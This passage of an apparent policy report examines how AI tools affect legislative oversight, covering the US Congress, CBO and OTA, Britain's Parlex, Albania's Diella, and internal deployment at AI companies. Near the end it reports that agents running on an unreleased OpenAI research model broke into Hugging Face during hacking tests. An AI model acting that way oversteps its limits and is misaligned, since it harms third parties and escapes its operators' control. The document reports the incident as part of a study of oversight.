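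A low success rate matters more when drafts take longer to check. If analysts throw away every failed draft and start again, AI saves time only when checking a draft takes less time than writing the summary from scratch multiplied by the success rate. For a summary that takes two hours to write, a 3% success rate saves time only if checking takes less than 3.6 minutes. At 50%, the limit is an hour. But analysts can usually repair a draft that has one bad sentence, and FedScoop does not report how many of the failures were of that kind, or how many first drafts by new human analysts would have passed.

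Wilson criticised the service's approach months before the result came out. In March the acting Librarian of Congress, whose institution includes the research service, had asked for $5.4 million for an AI platform while saying the service could not accept a single invented fact or bad citation. Wilson argued that no AI system can meet that standard today, so an expensive platform would sit unused. The service has good reason to be strict, because both parties rely on it and a wrong summary under its name would damage their trust in it. Wilson's criticism is stronger for work that stays inside the office. An aide looking for contradictions in an agency's testimony can use a tool that is wrong most of the time, provided each suggestion points to a page the aide can open.

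The trial is therefore good evidence that AI could not replace the service's analysts, but weak evidence about whether AI could help a committee investigate. In March the service still had thousands of bills without summaries. It plans to test ChatGPT, Claude, Google's AI, Perplexity and Microsoft Copilot in the fiscal year that began in October 2026. House aides already use products from four of those five suppliers.

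### Spending and dependence on one supplier

POPVOX, a company that publishes data about Congress, searched the House's spending records for payments to named AI suppliers. It found $156,693 in payments between January 2025 and March 2026. Of that, $70,985 came in the first quarter of 2026, 3.5 times as much as in the same quarter of 2025. Members' own offices spent about two-thirds of the total, and committees, which do most of the formal oversight, spent $33,902.

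The total is small, less than Epoch AI spent on testing models with Erdős's mathematics problems. House offices spent about $6.2 million in the same fifteen months on older kinds of data and legislative tracking services. The count leaves out free accounts, and the records show no payments identified as being for Copilot, which the House buys centrally. POPVOX found no payments to named AI suppliers in the Senate's records, but those records are harder to search, and the Senate gives its staff free licences.

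About 72% of the identified House spending on AI tools went to OpenAI. POPVOX's count includes Otter.ai, which transcribes meetings, and Descript, which edits recordings. Without those two, OpenAI's share rises to 88%. A separate count by CNBC is similar, with nearly 90% going to ChatGPT in the year to March 2026, according to Gizmodo's *What Is Congress’s Favorite AI Tool?*. Actual use is less concentrated than spending because it includes thousands of Copilot licences, but POPVOX could not measure by how much.

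Dependence on one supplier is awkward for a legislature investigating that supplier. House committees may be using ChatGPT to help prepare questions for OpenAI, and a weakness in its answers about OpenAI would affect many offices at once. Staff can compare ChatGPT's answers with Claude's or Gemini's, which is a good reason for both chambers to keep several tools available.

Democratic members' offices spent $54,165 on named AI tools, more than three times the $15,782 spent by offices of the president's party, the Republicans, according to Quartz (2026). The gap may reflect differences in how offices pay for tools, but it suggests that the incoming Democratic majority's staff have had more practice with them.

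### Agents in the executive branch

Executive agencies publish inventories of their AI uses, but neither chamber of Congress publishes even a list of approved tools. Wilson told FedScoop that this makes it difficult to compare Congress with the executive. The clearest difference is in the use of agents. Wilson reported in May in *Keeping Pace*, a newsletter for congressional staff, that no parliament in the world had formally approved agents for internal use. By then Defense Department staff had built more than 103,000 semi-autonomous agents in about five weeks, using a Google tool that requires no programming.

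| Body | Approved AI tools | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Senate | Copilot Chat, Gemini, ChatGPT | None authorised as of September 2026 |
| House | Copilot, Gemini, ChatGPT, Claude, for set uses | None formally approved as of May 2026 |
| Defense Department | Includes Google's Gemini on its own platform | More than 103,000 built by staff, for unclassified work |

The number of agents is weak evidence of their quality, since many may have done one small job and then fallen out of use. Wilson lists tasks such as drafting reports, processing financial data and reviewing official strategy documents, none of which is strategic advice on handling Congress. But an employee who has built an agent to review strategy documents could build one to review a committee's past questions, and Senate staff have no authorised way to do the equivalent.

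The executive's access is also uneven. In February 2026 the administration told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to lift certain limits on military use, and in September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. Yet Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* reports that, according to Anthropic, use of Claude across federal civilian agencies has grown about twentyfold in a year, and that nobody has independently verified this figure. FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* reports that the Treasury and the health department use Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, to varying degrees.

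On 27 October Anthropic announced a 40% discount on usage for government bodies, covering the legislative and judicial branches as well as the executive, so price does not explain the difference between the branches. A Senate committee could buy Claude on the same terms as an executive department if the sergeant at arms allowed it. The Senate does not permit as much use of AI as the executive does, but it could change that without asking the president. It cannot give itself the early access to new models that the executive order gives the government. Wilson also believed in May that Anthropic's Project Glasswing included the executive but not Congress.

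### The Democratic majorities and their tools

The November 2026 elections gave Democrats at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Incoming chairs have promised to investigate AI companies, federal surveillance and the White House's ties to the industry. Two senior House Democrats had already asked about the president's use of chatbots.

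Power over AI in Congress will be spread among several committees. Hakeem Jeffries, the presumptive House speaker, has not ruled out a special panel on AI, but some future chairs are lobbying against one to protect their committees' jurisdiction. House members of both parties have also formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which can draw on its members' contacts after an AI incident but cannot issue subpoenas.

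Better AI tools will be more useful if Congress issues more subpoenas. A minority member whose requests go unanswered has little to read, whereas a chair who wins a dispute over documents may receive hundreds of thousands of pages a few weeks before a hearing. An administration that wanted to slow an investigation could hand over everything in no useful order. A large staff, or a small one with AI agents, could work through the pages, but a small staff with a chatbot might not finish in time.

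The new majorities can change this more easily than they can change the president's conduct. They will lead the Senate Rules Committee and the House Administration Committee, which deal with each chamber's use of AI. Schuman thinks the sergeant at arms would probably respond if Senate leaders' staff asked for faster approval. Moreno said in September that he hoped the Senate would let offices connect outside systems next year. News reports through early December mention no change to either chamber's AI rules, but neither chamber publishes them, so an unannounced change could go unnoticed.

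An aide in Jeffries's office had already used Claude to build a more ambitious program, Caucus Pulse, which monitored the public statements of House Democrats to help improve Jeffries's messaging, according to Truthout's *Jeffries Staffer Created AI Program to Monitor Communications of Democratic Caucus Members*. The aide fed it tens of thousands of posts bought from X. A spokesperson said that Jeffries had not known about it, and that the aide had run a short experiment in a personal capacity without official resources. The same method could track what an agency's officials have said about a programme over five years, but the aide used it to help a party leader follow the members who are about to choose him as speaker.

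## The Congressional Budget Office and the Office of Technology Assessment

Better AI tools would help the staff Congress already has. In the 1970s, Congress went further to counter the executive's advantage by hiring its own experts. It created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to explain new technologies and the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) in 1974 to check the president's figures. Congress stopped funding OTA in 1995, and CBO still contradicts presidents. Two cases cannot prove much, but they are a rare test of whether a legislature can match the executive's expertise by building its own.

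### The president's monopoly on budget figures

A 1921 law required the president to send Congress a budget for the whole government each year, and gave him a budget staff that became the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) in 1971. Congress passed its spending laws one at a time and had nobody to add them up. Members relied on the executive's estimates and often distrusted them, according to an essay from Brookings, a think tank.

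The arrangement broke down under President Richard Nixon, who would sign a spending bill and then refuse to spend the money on programmes he opposed, a practice known as impoundment. Congress responded with a law that made the president spend the money unless Congress approved the cut within 45 days. The same law set up a budget committee in each chamber and created CBO. Nixon signed it in July 1974, a month before he resigned over the Watergate scandal. Joyce (2024) points out in *The Congressional Budget and Impoundment Control Act at 50* that he was then at his weakest politically.

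CBO began in 1975 with four people sharing one office, according to its profile of its first director, the economist Alice Rivlin. Robert Reischauer, another of the four, later compared the House's idea of CBO to a manhole. Congress would lift the cover and drop in a bill, and twenty minutes later someone below would hand up a piece of paper with the cost on it. The Senate wanted detailed policy analysis as well as cost estimates, and Rivlin was its candidate for director.

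### What the law gave CBO

The leaders of the two chambers appoint the director for four years, on the budget committees' advice and "without regard to political affiliation", according to the U.S. Code's *Congressional Budget Office* (2024) chapter. Either chamber can remove the director by resolution. The law alone could not make CBO neutral. Rivlin decided that the office would never recommend a policy, and her Republican successor, Rudy Penner, kept her staff and rules.

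CBO also has a right to any available agency material that its director considers necessary. Until September 2024, agencies could withhold material if disclosing it would break the law. Congress then removed that exception, on the condition that CBO keeps the material as confidential as the agency must. Congress also specified that a later law can narrow CBO's right only if it names the provision that grants it.

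Even this right has gaps. For years the Education Department gave CBO income data on people with federal grants and student loans. In 2024 the department began taking some of these data directly from the tax authority. Nobody intended to obstruct CBO, but those data became tax records that it is not allowed to see. In *Testimony on the Congressional Budget Office’s Request for Appropriations*, CBO's director, Phillip Swagel, told a House subcommittee in 2026 that this would significantly reduce the agency's ability to analyse student aid, and asked Congress to amend the tax code.

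The most important provision may be the requirement that CBO estimate the cost of every bill a committee sends to the floor, except annual spending bills. Joyce counts an average of 668 formal estimates a year between 2015 and 2023, and many more informal ones. Committees often rewrite a bill after an early estimate shows that it would cost more than they intended.

### The Clinton health plan and other disputes

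In 1994 President Bill Clinton's administration said that its plan to reform health insurance would reduce the federal deficit over ten years, but CBO estimated that the plan would increase it. CBO also concluded that money passing through the plan's new "health alliances" belonged in the federal budget, which helped opponents describe the plan as a huge expansion of government. CBO works for Congress, and Democrats controlled both chambers, so it was contradicting a president from the majority's own party. Joyce thinks the estimate contributed to the plan's defeat, though the plan had many other problems.

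Before CBO existed, legislators and reporters could doubt the White House's numbers but had no alternative source. Joyce finds that CBO has since replaced OMB as the main source of credible budget information. CBO also influenced White House figures before they were published. Former OMB career officials reported using the prospect of a competing CBO estimate to talk political appointees out of exaggerated claims. Part of an overseer's value therefore comes from leaders expecting somebody competent to check their claims, an effect that the overseer's published work does not show.

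CBO and the White House still disagree widely. Deficits under the president's fiscal 2027 budget would be $7.7 trillion higher between 2026 and 2036 on CBO's assumptions than on OMB's, according to the American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank. Most of the difference comes from the two offices' starting projections and economic forecasts, and nobody will know for years which was closer. CBO gives Congress a credible second opinion but cannot make Congress act on it. Joyce finds that CBO's influence over the overall budget has been more limited in the past fifteen years, when Congress passed expensive laws such as the 2017 tax cuts without much concern for deficits.

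### How OTA worked and why it closed

Anyone in Congress who deals with AI companies today would recognise the complaint that led to OTA. In 1963 Senator Edward Bartlett objected that committees took advice on scientific programmes from the scientists who had designed them and would spend the money. During the 1972 debate, Representative Charles Mosher said that Congress was "constantly outmanned and outgunned" by the agencies' experts.

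A board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, governed the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020) explains that a study could begin only at the request of a committee chair, the board, or the director after consulting the board. A committee's senior minority member had to make requests through the chair. OTA's staff then gathered evidence, often with outside contractors, and wrote a report that set out the issues without recommending a policy. OTA produced about 750 publications. Congress capped its staff at 143 from the mid-1980s, and its budget reached $21.3 million in 1995.

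Some members of Congress praised OTA's reports as thorough and balanced. Others complained that the reports took too long for the pace of lawmaking, cost too much, sometimes showed bias and served only a narrow group in Congress. The most damaging charge was that OTA duplicated other offices' work. As early as 1979, Senator Jim Sasser, who chaired the subcommittee that funded OTA, said that colleagues kept asking him about this. When Republicans took control of Congress in 1995 and set out to shrink the government, critics argued that the Government Accountability Office, the Congressional Research Service, the National Academies and universities could do OTA's work, and Congress ended the office's funding.

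Substitutes for the Office of Technology Assessment developed slowly. The Government Accountability Office produced 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019, and it did not set up a dedicated science team until 2019.

### Why CBO survived

In the year that Congress closed OTA, the same Republican majority was fighting to make Clinton use CBO's economic assumptions. CBO's forecasts were more pessimistic than OMB's, so they implied the larger spending cuts that Republicans wanted. The dispute helped cause what was then the longest government shutdown. Republicans had an immediate use for CBO and were not hostile to expert offices in general.

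| | CBO | OTA |
|---|---|---|
| What starts its work | The law, for most bills that leave committee, plus requests | A request from a committee chair, the board or the director |
| When the answer arrives | Almost always before the floor vote | Often too late, according to critics |
| Main supporters | The two budget committees | Its board and the committees that used it |
| Right to information from agencies | Yes | Yes |
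| Power to issue subpoenas | No | Yes, through its board |
| Staff | 274 in March 2026 | Capped at 143 |

OTA had stronger legal powers than CBO and a board that Congress had balanced by party, but neither saved it from closure. It lacked a regular role in lawmaking. A committee could ignore an OTA report and still pass its bill, whereas CBO supplied its cost estimate whether or not anyone had asked for it.

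Joyce draws on Philip Rocco's study of why CBO survived so many partisan attacks. Deficits persisted, so its work stayed relevant. The budget committees defended it because a strong CBO made them more powerful. Members who disliked its answers found it more useful to change the questions it was asked than to abolish it. Republicans, for example, pressed it to count the economic growth they expected from tax cuts.

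These explanations fit the history, but luck also played a part. If CBO's 1995 forecasts had been more optimistic than the White House's, the new majority would have had less reason to protect the agency.

### Enough capacity instead of equal capacity

CBO has always had far fewer staff than the executive, which shows that oversight does not require equal numbers. The agencies whose programmes it analyses employ around two million civilians, while CBO hopes to reach 285 people by the end of fiscal 2027. While reviewing a single defence bill for fiscal 2026, it analysed 2,809 amendments from 419 members, according to CBO (2026).

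CBO could succeed because it had a smaller job. The Clinton administration had to design a health system, win over interest groups and defend every part of the plan in public, while CBO had to work out what the plan would cost. An overseer has enough capacity if it can test, before the decision, the claims a leader's case depends on, and do so well enough that people outside the dispute take the result seriously. The capacity needed depends more on the claim than on how many people wrote it. A CBO analyst with last year's AI model may be able to check a claim just by rerunning a calculation that took a ministry's best model weeks to prepare.

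AI could still increase CBO's workload. If agencies and members' offices use it to draft ten times as many proposals, CBO will have ten times as many cost estimates to produce and will need AI just to keep up. CBO also expects to spend more than $7.1 million on cybersecurity this year, after somebody gained unauthorised access to some of its emails in 2025. Partly because of that spending, Swagel expected the staff to fall from 274 to about 268.

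Legislators need more than the ability to check figures to compete with a leader's strategy. CBO gives every member the same neutral answer. It will not tell the opposition which amendment would divide the president's supporters, or which week to force a vote. A neutral AI office would be limited in the same way, so legislators would still need strategic advice from staff who work for them alone.

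A leader can also choose moves that CBO never reviews. CBO's work begins when a committee approves a bill, but a president needs no bill to leave an audit office without a head. An office meant to catch such moves would need a different trigger, such as a vacancy that lasts longer than 90 days.

### Reviving OTA

Congress never repealed OTA's founding law, so it could reopen the office by appointing a new board and providing money. In 2019 the House included $6 million for this in a spending bill, but the final law left it out. Representative Mark Takano estimated that restarting OTA would cost $2.5 million and staffing it fully another $35 million, according to Herman in Civic Register. Tim Ryan, who chaired the subcommittee that would have had to find the money, predicted "a battle royale".

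Cost estimates have since risen. Transformer reports that OTA's final budget would be worth about $45 million today, and that Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation thinks an equivalent would now cost nearer $100 million. CBO's budget request is roughly $268,000 per employee. At that rate, Takano's $35 million would pay for about 130 people, close to OTA's old limit, and Graves's $100 million would pay for about 370. A smaller office with $100 million could instead buy computing power and offer salaries that AI researchers might consider.

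The Government Accountability Office's science team now does some of the Office of Technology Assessment's former work, although Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute calls it "better than nothing" rather than a replacement. In 2023 the Brennan Center argued for giving that team more money to find outside experts for members. A 2019 plan from the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, proposed a new body called the Congressional Futures Office. The plan blamed Congress's weakened "absorptive capacity", meaning its ability to recognise and use knowledge from outside. If that diagnosis is right, producing more good reports would change little. In a 2016 survey that the Brennan Center cites, 81% of senior congressional aides called access to good nonpartisan expertise very important, but 24% were very satisfied with what they had.

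Speed matters even more for AI than it did for OTA's subjects. Germany's equivalent of OTA, which still exists, published one of the first parliamentary studies of generative AI six months after ChatGPT's launch. That was fast for a parliamentary study but slow compared with recent AI progress.

A revived OTA would probably last longer if it copied CBO's routine. Congress could require it to write a short statement, within a fixed number of days, on every bill that governs AI or every model whose release the executive delays. OTA's old law obliges executive agencies to supply information when the office asks, so a new director could demand the administration's unpublished framework for early access to AI models. The administration might still refuse to hand over classified material, and the law would not oblige AI companies to provide their models.

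### Training, fellowships and expertise outside the executive

POPVOX Foundation's proposal is much cheaper. Its Congressional Capacity and Technology Office would start with six people and $1 million, and would train House members and staff, hold office hours and write practical guides. Wilson told the House subcommittee in March that staff at every training session she has given on Capitol Hill say they feel behind and unsure of what the rules allow. The House already has an AI centre, but it has operated without dedicated staff or money. The proposed office is modelled on the House's whistleblower office, a small body that the House set up to meet one need.

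The experiments with Pakistani judges and with startups suggest that training makes AI tools more useful, so $1 million could be well spent. But each of the six would have to support more than 70 members' offices, as well as the committees, and the Senate would get no help. The office would make aides better at asking an AI system about an agency's figures, but it would do no analysis of its own, so Congress would have no trusted answer when two aides got different replies.

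Wilson also asked for a $650,000 fund that would let eight support bodies each compare at least two AI products, with $250,000 for CBO and $100,000 for the Congressional Research Service. She wants the specialists who do the work to run the tests, arguing that nobody will use a tool they distrust. CBO's share is about a third of one per cent of its budget, enough for an experiment but not to equip the whole office.

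Fellowships temporarily place technically trained people in Congress. TechCongress places them in members' offices, and the Horizon Fellowship places them in both Congress and the agencies. TechCongress' *Should Congress Revive the Office of Technology Assessment?* (2018) relays the American Action Forum's suggestion that expanding the TechCongress programme could also build technical capacity. Outside funders pay for many fellowships, so these cost Congress little. Each fellow works for one member or committee and can therefore give the partisan advice that CBO cannot.

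Critics say these programmes too often have links to the technology industry. Kosar considers them broadly positive but asks why Congress relies on private money for expertise it could hire itself. Fellows also leave, and a member who loses their best AI adviser halfway through an investigation may have to start again with a newcomer.

The broadest proposal, in Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully* (2026), is to build up expertise in Congress, possibly through a new OTA, and in a technical network that state attorneys general, state regulators and courts could consult. The paper argues that American AI policy has wrongly assumed that technical expertise belongs in the executive. A new president can undo executive arrangements quickly, as President Donald Trump did when he rescinded his predecessor's AI order in his first week back in office. When the White House told the Commerce Department's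 testing unit to stop publishing its findings, an expert unit in Congress could have continued publishing its own.

Asterisk concedes that dispersed authority can slow down a good administration as well as a bad one, and expects the state network to be politically possible only under a Democratic president with the support of at least one chamber of Congress. Forethought also favours reviving OTA and would add tools built for legislators and judges. CBO's estimates depend on data from well-staffed agencies, so Congress would gain little from building up its own experts if doing so weakened the agencies.

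Kosar notes that Congress can make its support offices as large as it likes, and that they cost a tiny share of federal spending. Voters tend to think Congress already has too many staff, so few members want to argue for more. A new OTA would also need funding from a spending bill, which the president can veto, and the incoming Democratic majorities are well short of the two-thirds needed to override him. The House could probably set up a small training office of its own without the Senate or the president.

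## Ruling parties, opposition parties and government AI in Britain and Albania

Congress can decide how much to spend on experts, but an opposition party in a parliamentary system seldom can, because the government usually controls the majority that approves parliament's spending. The opposition depends on what it can buy, what volunteers give it, and what law or custom entitles it to. The British government has built an AI tool that helps ministers deal with parliament, and Albania's prime minister has promised AI assistants to his own party's members.

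### Parlex

The Incubator for AI, a team of developers inside the British government, built Parlex for civil servants as part of a set of tools named Humphrey. When an official asks what MPs think about banning gas boilers, for example, Parlex converts the question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then finds the passages in parliamentary records whose numbers are closest and has a language model summarise them, with links to the originals. Because it searches by meaning, it can find an MP who complained about heating costs without using the word "boiler".

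According to *Parlex*, the official description that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published in December 2025, the tool draws on debates since 2020, written questions to ministers since 2014, and parliament's public profiles of its members. About 400 civil servants had pilot accounts. The firewall admits only approved government internet addresses, and DSIT lists no users outside the civil service. On those terms, neither the opposition nor the governing party's backbenchers can use it.

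Ministers benefit from Parlex through their officials. Their private offices, the small teams that organise their work, use it to write briefings and prepare for debates. The officials in charge of a bill use it to find out what members think of the bill.

The government has described the purpose of its Parlex tool in two ways. *UK Government to use AI to predict MP response to policy* (Villegas, 2025) reported in January 2025 that the tool would let ministers prepare a "handling strategy" for getting laws through parliament. DSIT's project page, *Forecasting parliamentary reaction through past debate analysis*, uses the same phrase and presents Parlex as a guide to how parliament would react if it debated a policy tomorrow. But when asked in October 2025 which data had trained the tool to forecast reactions, the minister Ian Murray answered that it was a search and analysis tool and that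 no new model had been trained or forecasting system developed (Parallel Parliament's *Government* (2025) reproduces the exchange). DSIT's December description adds that Parlex is not meant to predict the outcome of bills, policies or elections.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. A summary of everything an MP has said about boilers is a rough forecast of what she will say next, and an official can use it to plan how to handle her without a numerical prediction. It is a poor forecast of how she will vote, since MPs mostly vote with their party. More than half of the MPs elected in July 2024 were new to the House of Commons, so they had short records to search.

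Parlex is probably most useful to ministers for dealing with their own party's MPs. The Decoder's *UK government building AI suite nicknamed "Humphrey" to modernize public services* describes it as a way to spot resistance among the governing party's members. A British government with a majority can lose a vote only if enough of its own MPs rebel, so these backbenchers are the overseers whose objections a minister most needs to know in advance. Ministers have always had whips, the MPs who manage party discipline, to find this out, and whips who talk to wavering members learn things that a search of the debates would not show.

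### Public records and staff time

Parlex saves the government time but gives it very little information that others lack, because parliament publishes all the underlying records for anyone to download. Three users told DSIT that researching one parliamentarian took one to three minutes with the tool, and they estimated 30 to 60 minutes without it. At those rates, researching 100 possible rebels would take officials 50 to 100 hours by hand and about two to five hours with Parlex. Three people's estimates are weak evidence, and DSIT tells users to check the summaries against the sources, which could reduce the saving.

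An opposition party could get a similar tool without the government's help. Dods, which sells parliamentary monitoring, offers AI question answering, automatic transcripts and alerts (Dods' *AI Transparency & Responsible Use Policy*). A parliament can also supply such a tool itself. Ontario's legislature lets anyone search its debates back to March 1974 by asking a question in plain words (Legislative Assembly of Ontario's *Hansard search*). This serves the government, the opposition and the public equally, and covers almost half a century more than Parlex does.

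The opposition may even have access to a better model than the government. In December 2025 Parlex ran on an August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, while any researcher with a paid ChatGPT subscription could use a newer model. The Labour MP Mike Reader told PoliticsHome that many colleagues use ChatGPT daily to draft letters and speeches. Parliament has also run a trial for some MPs of Microsoft Copilot, which civil servants across government already use widely.

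Other tools in the Humphrey set handle material that the opposition cannot see. Redbox gives officials secure access to language models for their own papers. Parallel Parliament's *Electronic Government*, another ministerial answer, reports a test with 282 users in which 89% seemed to save time, with a median saving of two hours a week on the task they used it for most. If 4,000 officials in a department each saved that much, they would gain 8,000 hours a week, the work of more than 200 people. An opposition team of 20 with an equally good tool would gain 40 hours, or roughly one extra person. Equal tools would leave the 200-to-1 staff ratio between the department and the team unchanged, but the extra person could matter a great deal if the team would otherwise have had nobody to read a particular bill.

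Consult, another Humphrey tool, sorts the public's replies to a government consultation into themes. Reviewers could check the themes in a median of 23 seconds per reply. The department holds the replies, so if it publishes only its own summary, an opposition party cannot analyse them itself, even with a better model than Consult's.

### Albania's 83 assistants

In October 2025 Edi Rama, Albania's prime minister and leader of the Socialist Party, told a conference in Berlin that Diella was pregnant with 83 children. Diella is an AI system that began as a chatbot on the government's website, and Rama had presented it a month earlier as the world's first AI minister. The children were to be AI assistants for members of parliament. Euronews (2025) reported that they would take part in sessions and keep notes. In the Albanian Government's published transcript, Rama adds that they would know European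 Union law and suggest to members how to react. When a member came back from getting coffee, his assistant would tell him whether anybody had mentioned him and whether he should "counterattack".

Gulf News' *Albania’s AI 'minister' Diella 'pregnant' with 83 digital children* reports that the assistants were for the ruling party's members, although Rama spoke of one for each "member of our parliament". Must Share News' *Albanian PM says AI minister pregnant with 83 AI children* points out that the ruling Socialists hold 83 of the parliament's 140 seats. The other 57 members would have had no assistant.

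There is no public sign that the assistants exist. A year after Diella's appointment, her main project, an AI system for awarding public contracts, was still in development, and officials had only just finished writing its technical specifications, according to ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción, envuelta en un escándalo* (2026). Anti-corruption prosecutors had charged the head of the agency that runs Diella in an investigation into rigged contracts, though they had found no indication that anybody used Diella's platform for the fraud. The agency could have launched the assistants without announcing them, but Rama usually publicizes his launches.

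Unlike the British tool, the plan would still have given one party's members publicly funded advice from a government agency on how to answer their opponents in debate. British civil servants may brief a minister for a debate but may not work for the governing party's backbenchers.

The assistants' knowledge of EU law would probably have been their most valuable feature. Albania wants to finish the technical work of joining the EU by the end of 2027, which means adopting more than 4,000 laws and lesser regulations, or about 40 a week over two years. Rama said in Berlin that AI already does much of the translating and drafting, and that its accuracy had risen from about 85% to more than 98%, but nobody outside the government has confirmed those figures. Even at 98% accuracy, however the government measures it, members would have plenty of mistakes to look for. Jorida Tabaku of the opposition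 Democratic Party, who chairs parliament's committee on EU affairs, would not have had an assistant under Rama's plan. In El País' *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa en el que la IA combate* (2026), she said that AI could become a black box that centralises power if the system using it lacks integrity.

Socialist members might have had reasons to worry too. When the moderator in Berlin remarked on Diella's warm praise for her boss, Rama joked that she knows the party line. An assistant that tells 83 members how to react could easily give them all the same answer. If the agency that runs it kept their questions, the prime minister's office might also learn which members were thinking of rebelling. Rama did not say who would have access to the records.

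The Albanian opposition's disadvantages in 2026 had little to do with AI. When parliament debated the 2027 budget in November, disciplinary measures had sidelined 13 Democratic members (Manushi, 2026, *Parliament Debates 2027 Budget With 13 Opposition MPs Sidelined*). Even an excellent AI assistant could not have helped them take part.

Thirty-nine Democratic members had asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the decrees that made Rama responsible for Diella, and lost in October. The court held that Diella is a software platform with no legal personality or power to act independently, and had never been a member of the cabinet, according to Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin*. It added that responsibility for anything the state does through AI stays with the official the law puts in charge, which is close to what the opposition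 had asked for. The ruling would have little effect on party assistants, because an assistant that only advises members exercises no public power.

### What an opposition is already owed

Democracies already give opposition parties some help against governments that have far more staff. Since 1975 the British parliament has paid opposition parties for their parliamentary work with public money called Short Money, after the minister who introduced it. The amount depends mainly on the seats and votes each party won at the last election. The governing party gets nothing because it has the civil service.

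Before a British general election, the prime minister also lets senior civil servants hold confidential talks with opposition parties, a convention that dates from 1964. The officials ask about the party's plans so they can prepare to carry them out, but they do not advise on whether the plans are good. In the United States, presidents since 1952 have usually offered intelligence briefings to the other party's presidential candidate. No law requires this, and the president's own officials choose what the candidate hears.

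| Existing arrangement | What the opposition gets | A possible AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Short Money | Pay for its own researchers | A yearly computing allowance to spend with any supplier |
| Pre-election talks | Knowledge of how departments are organised | An account of the AI systems a new minister would inherit |
| Candidates' intelligence briefings | Some secret information, chosen by the government | The data behind AI analysis that ministers cite in public, with secret parts removed |

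The computing allowance would be the easiest to arrange. If a party had 20 researchers and each used £400 of computing a month, the total would be £96,000 a year, perhaps the cost of two more researchers. Parliament could pay it from the same budget as Short Money, but the Short Money formula would suit it badly, because a 200-page bill takes as much computing to analyse for a party with five MPs as for one with 120. Each party would need a flat sum before any share based on seats. The rule that parties may spend Short Money only on parliamentary business would also have to apply, since a model that can draft amendments can also write campaign leaflets.

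A government with a majority could cut the allowance, so it would also need protection. One option is to tie it to what ministers' offices spend on AI, so that the opposition's funding rises automatically when ministers' spending does. Departments could get around this by counting AI as general office software, and they would have an incentive to do so.

Privacy would matter as much as money. DSIT could probably open Parlex to MPs by adding parliament's network to the list of approved addresses. This would look generous, but the opposition would then be typing its plans into a system that the government runs. A party planning to surprise the government over the boiler bill would be better off with a copy of the software on parliament's own servers and a rule that ministers cannot see the logs.

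Forethought would go further and share strategic capabilities with all political parties on the same terms as the head of government. Opposition parties may benefit most from getting access at the same time as the government. If a minister's office received a model before its general release and used it to prepare for parliament, the opposition's leaders would get it on the same day. No existing arrangement works like this. Pre-election talks and candidates' briefings come only towards the end of a government's term, while ministers would use their models throughout it.

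### Whether commercial models are enough

For searching parliamentary records, opposition parties need no new right, because they can already buy what they need. A party can subscribe to a newer model than the one behind Parlex, or pay a company like Dods. The Metaculus tournaments also suggest that a skilled amateur can build a competitive forecasting system for a few thousand dollars. If public money bought each party its own Parlex, it would mostly replace money the party could have spent itself, though it would still help a party with five MPs.

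The argument that opposition parties can buy their own AI is much weaker where a subscription cannot supply what they lack. No company sells the unpublished replies a department receives to a consultation. A party also cannot buy a model that its developer has so far given only to the government, so the American fear of one party getting early access is worth taking seriously in countries that have no such scheme yet. A right to AI capacity should therefore put the department's data and the date of access to new models first, and treat subscriptions as the cheap part.

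Commercial access can also disappear, as it did when American export controls led Anthropic to shut down two models in June 2026. A British or Albanian opposition party that relied on those models would have lost them suddenly. Its government might have lost them too, but ministers can ask the American government for an exception. An open-weight model on parliament's own servers would avoid that risk.

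## AI company leaders, their boards and outside evaluators

An opposition party can usually buy a model as good as the government's, because AI companies want its business. But an AI company's executives can also use models that the company has not put on sale. This use of a model inside the company, before or without release, is called internal deployment. It puts the heads of AI companies ahead of everyone who oversees them, including their own directors.

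### An unreleased model at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI was running hacking tests on a research model that it did not intend to sell. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the non-profit evaluator METR, describes how agents running mostly on this model broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on this and other models, some with budgets large enough to run for days. After the attack, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model and told METR that OpenAI's researchers could no longer use it. OpenAI alone decided who could use the model, how much computing power it got and when to switch it off.

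Even the US executive branch might not have had early access to this model, because Trump's order ties that access to an upcoming release, and OpenAI did not plan to release the model.

A chief executive facing a regulator's inquiry could ask the company's newest internal model how to handle it. The model could run without the public version's restrictions, read the company's files and use as much computing power as the executive chose. The regulator's lawyers would have the commercial version and whatever documents the company sent. There is no public evidence that any executive has done this, and OpenAI's research model was attempting hacking exercises, not giving advice. But an executive who wanted such advice would not need permission from anyone outside the company.

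### Directors and employees

The board has the strongest formal power over a chief executive because it can dismiss him. OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and he returned within days. A good strategic adviser might have warned the directors about the staff's reaction.

Directors get most of their information about a company from the people they supervise. If a director wants a second opinion on whether a model is safe to release, the obvious AI to ask is the company's own, but management configures that AI and may be able to read the logs. Forethought's rule would give board members the same access as the executives, but management would still choose which files the board's AI could search. A board needs its own account, a right to the underlying test results, and someone outside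 the chief executive's staff to help interpret them.

Employees often know more than directors, since they use the strongest models and see the arguments about them. Forethought expects companies to restrict this access as models become more dangerous. Employees can also lose their jobs. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three people for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe OpenAI fired them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Balesni said former colleagues feared the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders.

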